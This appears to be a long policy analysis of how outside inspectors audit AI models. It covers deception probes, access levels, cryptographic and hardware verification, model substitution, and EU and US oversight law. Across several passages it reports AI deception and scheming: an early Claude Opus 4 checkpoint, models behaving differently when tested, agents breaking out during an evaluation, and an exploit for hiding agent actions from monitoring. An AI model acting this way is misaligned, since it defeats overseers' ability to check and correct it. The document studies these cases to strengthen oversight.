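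With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the others. They did no better than guessing on one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from the one it would otherwise choose. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the hidden instruction to deceive. If so, adding layers and examples would tune a probe more closely to that instruction, which doesn't help when the lie has another cause. An auditor looking for a kind of deception nobody has seen before can't train a probe on it, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

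Goyal and colleagues call the resources "fungible", meaning that one can partly stand in for another, and they draw curves through combinations that give equally good audits. On familiar lies, a probe with 3,000 conversations and no view of the layers reached 0.90, while one with 100 conversations and a single layer reached 0.92. A developer unwilling to reveal activations could therefore offer many more conversations instead, with only a small loss in the auditor's accuracy. The best result, 0.98, required both many conversations and access to activations. But for swapped responses, no number of queries made up for seeing only the decision.

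The exchange rates probably won't carry over to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and a few dozen internal units. The language models were much larger, but all were more than a year old, and the lies came from a benchmark. Results also varied between models of similar size. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule about access based on one could be wrong for the other. Probes are also only one auditing method, and a better one might get more from the same access. To draw the curves for a particular frontier model, a researcher would need every level of access to it, including the levels its developer wants to withhold. The experiments did not test access to weights or training data.

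### What reading cannot rule out

Developers and regulators often want assurance that a model has no dangerous behaviour, but no method of reading a model can certify that. If a tool finds planted behaviours half the time, a clean report from it is weak reassurance, and nobody knows how often it finds behaviours that weren't planted. Anthropic asks how anyone could rule out problems that its own audits missed. Cryptographers have shown that, for at least some kinds of model, whoever trains the model could plant a behaviour that no practical inspection would detect.

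Models tend to behave differently when they recognise a test, and this hampers some kinds of reading more than others. If Larkspur's assistant treats an inspector's questions as a test, the inspector records activations that may differ from those in real use. A probe might detect that recognition, but to train it the inspector would need examples that the model had certainly taken for real use. The stored weights and the training data stay the same whether or not the model recognises a test. This is one reason to value the training data, though knowing what a model learned from doesn't establish what it will do.

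Inspectors may also have too much to read. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that its investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, expect a similar problem in any large audit of a deployed system, because software must first filter the records and may discard the wrong ones. They also ask who audits an auditor that is itself an AI model. A partial answer is to hide known problems among the records and count how many the AI reader finds, which at least measures its performance on problems of that kind.

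### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the risk. They think queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. For a large jump in ability, they suggest partial access to internals and substantial information. They would reserve full access for step changes, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result, and for developers with tools that protect their secrets. They also count time as a form of access. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest period in their scheme is more than 20 working days.

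Goyal and colleagues propose setting access, queries and computing power together for each kind of audit, which fits their results better than a single scale for all audits. A fairness audit doesn't need most of what a search for deception requires, and a developer has good reason to refuse access that wouldn't improve the audit.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat a model's safeguards, and that long evaluations take up staff time and can delay a release. They believe controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms would mostly solve these problems. A developer could also cite *AuditBench* as evidence that auditors do well enough without access to activations, provided the developer also offered them the unusual forms of querying that worked best there.

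Developers' own research makes it harder for them to refuse outside overseers access to training data. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both treat the data as central to finding the hidden objective, in DeepMind's account of the 2025 game and Anthropic's replays of it. Yet Vadlamani and colleagues say companies are increasingly restrictive about their data. They write that, usually, a developer's own staff audit the datasets, while trusted outside auditors assess documentation and run tests under controlled access.

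## Checking that the inspected model is the model in use

Suppose the inspector examines Larkspur's assistant thoroughly and finds no preference for the company's headphones. Shoppers may still get biased advice, because Larkspur chose which checkpoint, system prompt and records the inspector saw. Larkspur could have provided a checkpoint from before the preference appeared, or it could replace the model a week after the inspector leaves.

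A mismatch can also arise without bad intentions. Hurel and colleagues note that tests before a release typically use development checkpoints, which the developer may then train further. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators often can't verify what developers tell them about a model, and that independent replication requires continued access to the model after an update replaces it.

Other substitutions save the developer money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several that a customer would struggle to notice: a smaller model at busy times, weights rounded to fewer digits, skipped layers, a shortened conversation history, less hidden reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar question.

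### Committing to one set of weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives the same string. The inspector can hash Larkspur's weights on the day of the inspection and publish the string without revealing the weights. If Larkspur later produces a different file and calls it the inspected model, its string won't match the published one.

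An ordinary hash is quick to compute even for a large model, because the computer reads the file only once. Commitments that support later proofs take longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights for models of up to 13 billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest.

The inspector must hash the file that the inspected model runs from. An inspector who has only the developer's interface never sees that file and has to accept whatever hash the developer supplies. The commitment also needs to cover more than the weights. When Larkspur's preference came from a line in the system prompt, the hash of the weights would have been the same with or without that line. Song's scheme therefore also commits the provider to its hidden prompts, number formats and rule for choosing each token.

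Even a complete commitment only identifies a set of files. Larkspur could publish it and run something else.

### Attestation by the hardware

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how secure enclaves can provide evidence of what a machine is running. Each chip derives a signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs a report of the hashes. The inspector supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The inspector then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect. If anyone can rebuild that software from public code and get the same hashes, the inspector can also find out what it does.

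In this design, the weights enter the enclave as the developer's private data after the enclave has started, so a report on the software doesn't establish which weights it loaded. The approved software would also have to hash the weights as they arrived and report the hash, so that the inspector could compare it with the hash from the inspection.

In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tried the approach on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model ran in an enclave with a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the computing overhead below 5%. The researchers have not yet extended the method to larger models, which need many chips working together.

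The guarantee normally depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation reports. The evaluators could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini because some of it was proprietary. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), one of the evaluators, knowingly accepted this arrangement. The attestation also covered a machine set up for the test, so it provides no evidence about the machines that answer the public.

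A developer could also attest to its live service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt. If such a policy included the inspector's hash, a shopper's phone could refuse to send questions to any server that failed the check. Song objects that attestation still depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware and does not cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

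### Proving that a test used the committed weights

A zero-knowledge proof could show that Larkspur's committed weights produced the 2,000 headphone answers, without revealing the weights. The developer's software generates the proof file from the weights, questions and answers, and anyone can check that file against the published commitment.

The checker can verify the calculation without repeating all of it. The developer's software expresses the calculation as polynomials that match only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points. If the checker picks one point at random from a million, a false calculation has at most a three-in-a-million chance of passing, and real systems choose from far more points. The developer must commit to the polynomials before learning which point the checker will pick. Random masking prevents the values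 at that point from revealing the weights.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system that does not hide the weights and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, which does. Song's system tries to reduce the work by checking only a random sample of the computation.

| System | Model tested | What one proof covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion weights | a whole reply | 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the model |
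| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | one token by default | 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server needs to process the prompt |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion weights | a random sample of steps | 450 seconds of GPU time |

Song also reports more limited demonstrations on models of up to 30 billion weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

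Proving all 2,000 headphone answers would cost $128 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, if each answer were that long. That is affordable for an audit, but a company answering millions of questions a day could hardly prove every answer. Solberg also calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models or auditors who are already allowed to read the weights.

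Another weakness of Sable and FlashProve is that their proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary servers use decimal approximations, and their rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests they process together. The whole-number version of one 32-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. If Larkspur serves the original, a valid proof applies to a similar model rather than the one in use. Solberg's solution is to serve the whole-number version to users too, although it is somewhat less accurate.

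Song instead checks the ordinary calculation and allows for rounding. But under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Reducing that allowance to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times the resources. Song argues that the defaults catch the substitutions providers are likely to make, because sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes nearly every step wrong.

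An option that needs less computation is to commit to a record of the whole calculation and let the checker inspect a few random parts of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a 7-billion-weight model. The paper's own protocol committed to the record in 5.8 milliseconds. But each check reveals some of the model's weights and activations, and the sample could miss a small error.

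### Comparing the answers that users receive

An auditor can also check the live service through its answers, without special hardware or proofs. The auditor uses the inspected weights to calculate the probability that the model assigns to each token of an answer the service returned. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses this approach to look for answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce. The check takes little more computation than running the model on the same text.

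An auditor without the weights can collect sample answers from the inspected model and compare later answers with them statistically. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested this on 16 models, replacing each one in turn with each of the others. When averaged over 1,000 audits per pair, the evidence distinguished complete substitution from honest service in all 240 pairs, including pairs of Claude models.

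Partial substitution is harder to catch, and *API-TAIL* treats it as the more realistic case because it saves money while leaving most answers unchanged. An honest provider's system prompt or randomness settings may differ from the auditor's, which can look like substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider that recognises the auditor's questions can send them to the genuine model. The questions therefore need to resemble ordinary traffic.

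A cooperative developer can make recognition much more reliable. In *TOPLOC*, Ong et al. have the server return a 258-byte fingerprint of its activations for every 32 tokens, which a verifier with the weights can check. They report no errors in their tests. Song rules out such methods for ordinary customers of closed models, who don't have the weights, but an inspector with read access might have them.

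Suppose Larkspur sends a random 1% of requests to a cheaper model. If each check detects that model without error, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of detecting at least one substitution. If a check detects only a fraction s of the substituted answers, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.01s)^300.

| Share of substituted answers recognised | Chance of at least one catch in 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
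|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 20% | 45% | 1,497 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the check never flags a genuine answer. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, an honest service would also have a 95% chance of at least one flag in 300 checks, so the auditor would have to compare totals rather than accuse Larkspur over a single flag. Even if the check caught every answer from the cheaper model, 300 checks would produce an average of about 6 flags, compared with 3 for an honest service, and that difference could easily be chance. With 3,000 checks the averages would be about 60 and 30, a much more convincing difference.

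### Enforcing read-only access

The same enclaves can limit what the inspector does. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers need protection for their weights and evaluators need it for their test questions.

OpenMined's software, PySyft, sends the inspector's code to the data. As in the proposal Casper and colleagues describe, the inspector first writes the test against a mock version of the model. Both parties then review the code that will run. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the software can restrict that part to a list of operations that cannot send data out. Once both approve, the enclave receives the real model and questions, runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The inspector never holds the weights, and the process does not write to the model that users get.

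*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes OpenMined's 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute. The assets treated as secret were the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of machine time. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

The 2026 pilot with Google used real confidential assets. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, brought private prompts about harmful content in Singapore, and AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations.

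Query-only systems are more restrictive. The inspector submits queries about the data, and the developer runs them and returns summaries. Anthropic (2026) tried this with Anthropic Insights, its staff's tool for studying how people use its Claude models. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing any of them.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how each research group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as what task the user was working on. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. Anthropic then drew the samples and ran the questions on them. Claude sorted the open-ended answers into clusters and described each one, and the tool dropped any cluster that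 was too small. Anthropic's staff reviewed the descriptions before releasing them and removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly to hide how users had evaded safeguards. They also withheld all results from one Oxford question because they suspected its wording had misled Claude.

The researchers chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings. They had to take Anthropic's word that the samples were random, the software ran as described and the redactions were justified. They also had to trust Claude's reading of the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals, and that the tool tends to overstate problems. Its earlier accuracy tests covered the topics of conversations but not judgements about users' emotions, which were part of the Oxford study. METR partly checked Claude's estimates of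 how long tasks take by comparing them with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two correlated.

Anthropic commissioned an outside audit, in which a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. This supports the claim that the system protects privacy, but the team did not check whether the summaries were accurate. The findings also don't cover business customers or people who use Claude through its programming interface, because the samples excluded them.

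An enclave could reduce the trust required by attesting that the agreed software had processed a particular set of conversations. The researchers would still need a way to know that Anthropic had included all the relevant conversations.

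## Who can act on what inspectors find

Suppose the inspector has confirmed that Larkspur's live assistant chooses the company's own headphones in 1,400 of 2,000 answers. Larkspur can read the report and carry on as before. The finding makes Larkspur answerable only if it reaches someone, not necessarily the inspector, who can impose serious consequences for ignoring it.

### Who can make a finding costly

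The company's board can act fastest. Directors can postpone a release or dismiss the executive in charge without waiting for a court. But they also answer to shareholders, who may be happy if inspectors find that the assistant promotes a product such as headphones. Customers can leave if they hear about the finding and have a good alternative.

Insurers can put a price on a finding. Suppose an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year that rival manufacturers will win $200 million from Larkspur, an expected loss of $2 million. If the inspector's report leads the insurer to raise its estimate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $6 million, and the insurer can add $4 million to the premium or refuse cover. The inspector needs no legal authority for this, but the insurer has to see the report and believe it.

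Courts can act only after somebody sues, and a rival could then offer the inspector's count as evidence. Regulators can open cases themselves if a law covers the conduct. Legislators can question executives in public and later change the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies after Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Hearings can embarrass a company but can't impose fines. New laws are less certain because Republicans hold the White House, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The public has no formal power, but its attention gives the others a reason to act.

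The size of the penalty matters as well as its likelihood. Suppose that correcting the assistant would cost Larkspur $5 million, including lost sales, and that Larkspur puts the chance of punishment at 10%. If it cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to change its mind, because 10% of $50 million is $5 million. A more convincing finding raises the chance of punishment but not the maximum fine, which depends on the law.

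### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power both to inspect models and to order changes. Article 91 lets it request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the foundation of the enforcement system, since the Commission can fine developers that fail to respond or mislead it.

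If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code, but not to weights.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission request a model's weights, along with access to the servers that run the model and anything else the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This addresses the worry that a developer can watch an audit on its own machines and work out what the evaluators suspect.

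The regulation allows slightly more than reading, since evaluators may get access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". This most naturally means a temporary change, such as overwriting an activation during a test. But the regulation doesn't limit changes to a separate copy of the model, and employee-level access could extend to retraining. A developer that objected would have to rely on the general rule that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

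The Commission can appoint outside experts to inspect models. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Applied strictly, this criterion could exclude much of the field, which consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR. The experts only evaluate, and the Commission decides what to do with their results.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Although these are formally requests, Article 101 allows fines for refusing them. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission's regulation also allows interim measures before formal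 proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. These require a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement (one that the evidence supports at first sight).

The EU's code of practice is a separate, voluntary route, and its promise of "appropriate" access is loosely worded. One standard the code accepts is "best practice", which Charnock and colleagues think currently means querying the model with minimal information about it. If they are right, a company could follow the code without letting an outside evaluator see any weights. Article 92 provides the compulsory access, but the Commission has to decide to use it.

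### American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. Developers must assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither law requires an outside audit.

Self-reporting laws can fail to cover serious events. California's reporting duty under SB 53 didn't apply when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* explains that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", a term centred on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke out.

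In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Each must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

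Developers must separately report critical safety incidents to Illinois's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that the emergency management agency will receive regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models.

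Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If a fix cost $5 million, a developer would spend less by paying the fine for one violation, even if it were certain to be fined. The audits may therefore influence developers more through customers, insurers and the press than through fines.

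The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, which largely explains why NPR could report in the autumn of 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations. A compliance audit also differs from an evaluation because it checks whether a company has done what the law and its own safety framework require. A company could pass the audit without the auditor testing any model.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who the inspectors should be. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose certified model injured someone could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A developer that refused a certifier's demands would have lost legal protection, so the certifier would have had some command over developers by the test applied earlier to Larkspur. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given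 the public a way to report their misconduct.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026, would more fully separate the power to inspect from the power to give orders. It would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Because a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily, the biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

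Auditors and verifiers would get access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. "Systems" might include weights, but the provisions on inspectors' access don't mention them. Weights do appear in a list of things that states could no longer require developers to show auditors, so a developer could argue that the omission was deliberate. Developers could also make auditors work on site and restrict their note-taking.

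At least every six months, the verifier would send its findings to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give the Under Secretary an opinion on whether this was adequate. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report, but no one would have to publish the verifier's later opinion.

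A verifier could recommend changes but not order them. A developer that failed to reply would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not explicitly require it to carry out the recommendations. The bill even protects a verifier's licence if a model proves unsafe because the developer ignored adequate advice. This is close to Lindberg's minimum for accountability, a right to punish someone for refusing to explain. The Under Secretary might go further, since the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase could refer to developers, verifiers or both.

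The bill legally requires a developer to follow the safety framework it wrote. If the developer broke that framework, the US Attorney General could use the auditor's evidence to ask a court for a fine and an order to comply.

The Secretary of Commerce would have the strongest power, and could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, might consider that affordable, but wilful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison.

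The bill has not become law. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which could end the Illinois audits before they start. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. No new bill text had followed by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

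Under H.R. 9917, the kill switch bill in that headline, developers would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill does not provide for regular inspections. Like California's law, it leaves out incidents that happen during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act might have covered the Hugging Face attack, since its definition of a reportable incident includes "loss of control" of a model and makes no exception for tests.

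### Voluntary inspection

The federal government already inspects some models by agreement. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give it 30 days of access before a release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September a coalition of advocacy groups objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) and asked the president to publish it. Without it, outsiders can't tell what officials look for or how they would act on what they find.

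Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. NPR reports that they promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The steps are voluntary, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

The table sets out who can inspect, who publishes and who can order a change under each arrangement.

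| Arrangement | Inspect | Publish | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission and its experts, up to the weights | No duty in Article 92 to publish an evaluation | Commission, with fines and limits on sale |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor required | Developer, about itself | No order to change a model; state can seek fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Audit results, under rules in the law | Attorney General can seek fines |
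| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly auditor; licensed verifier for the biggest developers | Developer, with redactions | Courts; Commerce Secretary in emergencies |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal government, by agreement | Review framework confidential | Nobody |
| White House accord | Outside auditor or evaluator, by agreement | Left to the companies | Nobody |

### Whether reading without sanctions is only disclosure

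One objection to read-only oversight is that inspectors who can't punish anyone can only disclose what they find. A developer could let them in, publish their report and change nothing, much like Ackerman's officials who opened their ledgers.

The objection holds for the White House accord, under which nobody has a duty to receive a finding or the legal power to act on it. Boards and customers may still react, but a company can choose not to tell its customers.

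This argument is much weaker against laws that give someone other than the inspector the power to impose sanctions. In Illinois, an auditor will inspect and the Attorney General will impose fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could not suspend a model, but its warning could lead the Commerce Secretary to do so within days. The audit offices Bovens describes also leave sanctions to others.

Separating the roles also gives someone else a chance to catch the inspector's mistakes. An inspector with the power to suspend models might have acted on all three false alarms in the British sandbagging exercise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to make a separate written determination and show at a hearing that adequate evidence supported it.

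But officials may not act on what an inspector finds. The Attorney General may have other priorities, or may see only a redacted report. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule helps by preventing verifiers from delaying reports of alarming findings. Both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also demand the unredacted report, though they would still have to be willing to act on it.

### Whether the power to order is already command

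The opposite objection is that a body which can both inspect a model and give orders to its developer has command over the model, even if it never changes the weights. If the European Commission demands a safeguard and the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it or keep the model off the market. That counts as command by the test applied to Larkspur, and defenders of the European system should admit it. The better defence is that the law limits what the Commission can command and lets others check the Commission.

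The Commission's powers are limited mainly by subject matter. It can act against breaches of the AI Act and serious systemic risks, but it has no general power to improve models. A model's preference for Larkspur's headphones would almost certainly not be a breach or a serious systemic risk, so an official who disliked it could do nothing under these articles. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is narrower, because it applies only to an imminent catastrophe.

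Under its own regulation, the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, before it can impose a fine. The developer receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file. The developer can then challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

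These protections are weakest when a government acts quickly. The regulation sets no minimum reply period for interim measures, so the Commission could keep a model off the market before the developer had made its full case. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without notice if the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final order.

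A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts. A federal court could set the order aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the court would mostly check whether the Secretary had a reasoned basis for the decision. A mistaken finding can still have a reasoned basis, so a company could lose several months of sales over a false alarm and fail to get the order overturned.

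Neither text lets officials change the served weights as a sanction. The developer decides how to meet a demand, or can withdraw the model. This choice may mean little in practice, though, because the Secretary could restrict a model until it has a particular safeguard. For example, an order might forbid public use of a model until it had a filter that blocked requests to write malware. The developer could keep the model offline, but would have to install the filter before offering it to customers.

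## How findings change a model

Most inspectors lack the European Commission's power to give a developer orders, but developers still change models because of inspectors' reports. The no-command premise is that someone who cannot change a model cannot decide what it does. Whether these changes undermine that premise depends on how the reports lead to them.

Suppose Larkspur responds to the inspector's report by retraining the assistant, and the new version chooses the company's headphones in 1,250 of the 2,000 answers, down from 1,400. The inspector reports that too, Larkspur retrains again, and the inspector accepts the next version, which chooses them in 1,010. Larkspur made every change and could have stopped at 1,250. But the inspector wrote the questions and decided what number was low enough, and by the end Larkspur's engineers were training the assistant to reach it.

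### Models that changed after outside findings

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint for scheming, or covertly working against its developer's intentions. *notes on claude 4 system card*, a LessWrong post, quotes Apollo's conclusion. Apollo did not think the checkpoint was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But the checkpoint deceived people so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

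Anthropic replied that its own staff had already seen much the same behaviour. It blamed most of the problem on the checkpoint's readiness to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt, a fault it had not yet corrected. The version Anthropic later released had changed in the direction Apollo wanted, but Anthropic might have made the same change without Apollo. A commenter in *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final model.

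There is better evidence that outsiders changed OpenAI's assessment of two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the flaws in 2025. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first considered them "useless" to an attacker because of existing safeguards. Researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's announcement.

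The UK AI Security Institute worked even more closely with OpenAI. Between May and August 2025 it tested safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, using unreleased prototypes. They were in contact weekly, so the testing was almost part of development. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says that evaluations by CAISI and the British institute led both OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their security. OpenAI describes its arrangements with the institutes as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

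OpenAI also recruited 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack ChatGPT Agent. The researchers chose the attacks, and VentureBeat reports that 16 of their 110 attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI's engineers used the findings to write fixes before the launch.

In 2026 METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The evaluators also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked the patches when the findings became public in October, so outsiders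 had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws.

A government can also affect who gets a model without asking for changes to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the June launch. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners instead of a general release. Whether the government was only steering or giving something closer to an order depends on whether OpenAI had reason to fear a penalty for declining, such as the loss of federal contracts.

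These cases show that outsiders without write access can cause changes, but not that they can get a developer to make a change it opposes. OpenAI presumably wanted to fix a flaw that let strangers take over its users' agents. To learn who decides, one would need a case in which the developer believed the finding, disliked the proposed change and made it anyway. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 comes closest, but Anthropic says it largely agreed about the problem.

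### When a test becomes a training target

An inspector who tests successive versions of a model also affects which one is released. Suppose a test misses a fault 20% of the time, and Larkspur submits five retrained versions that all still have it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Larkspur could then release that version in good faith, and the inspector would have helped choose a model whose fault the test missed.

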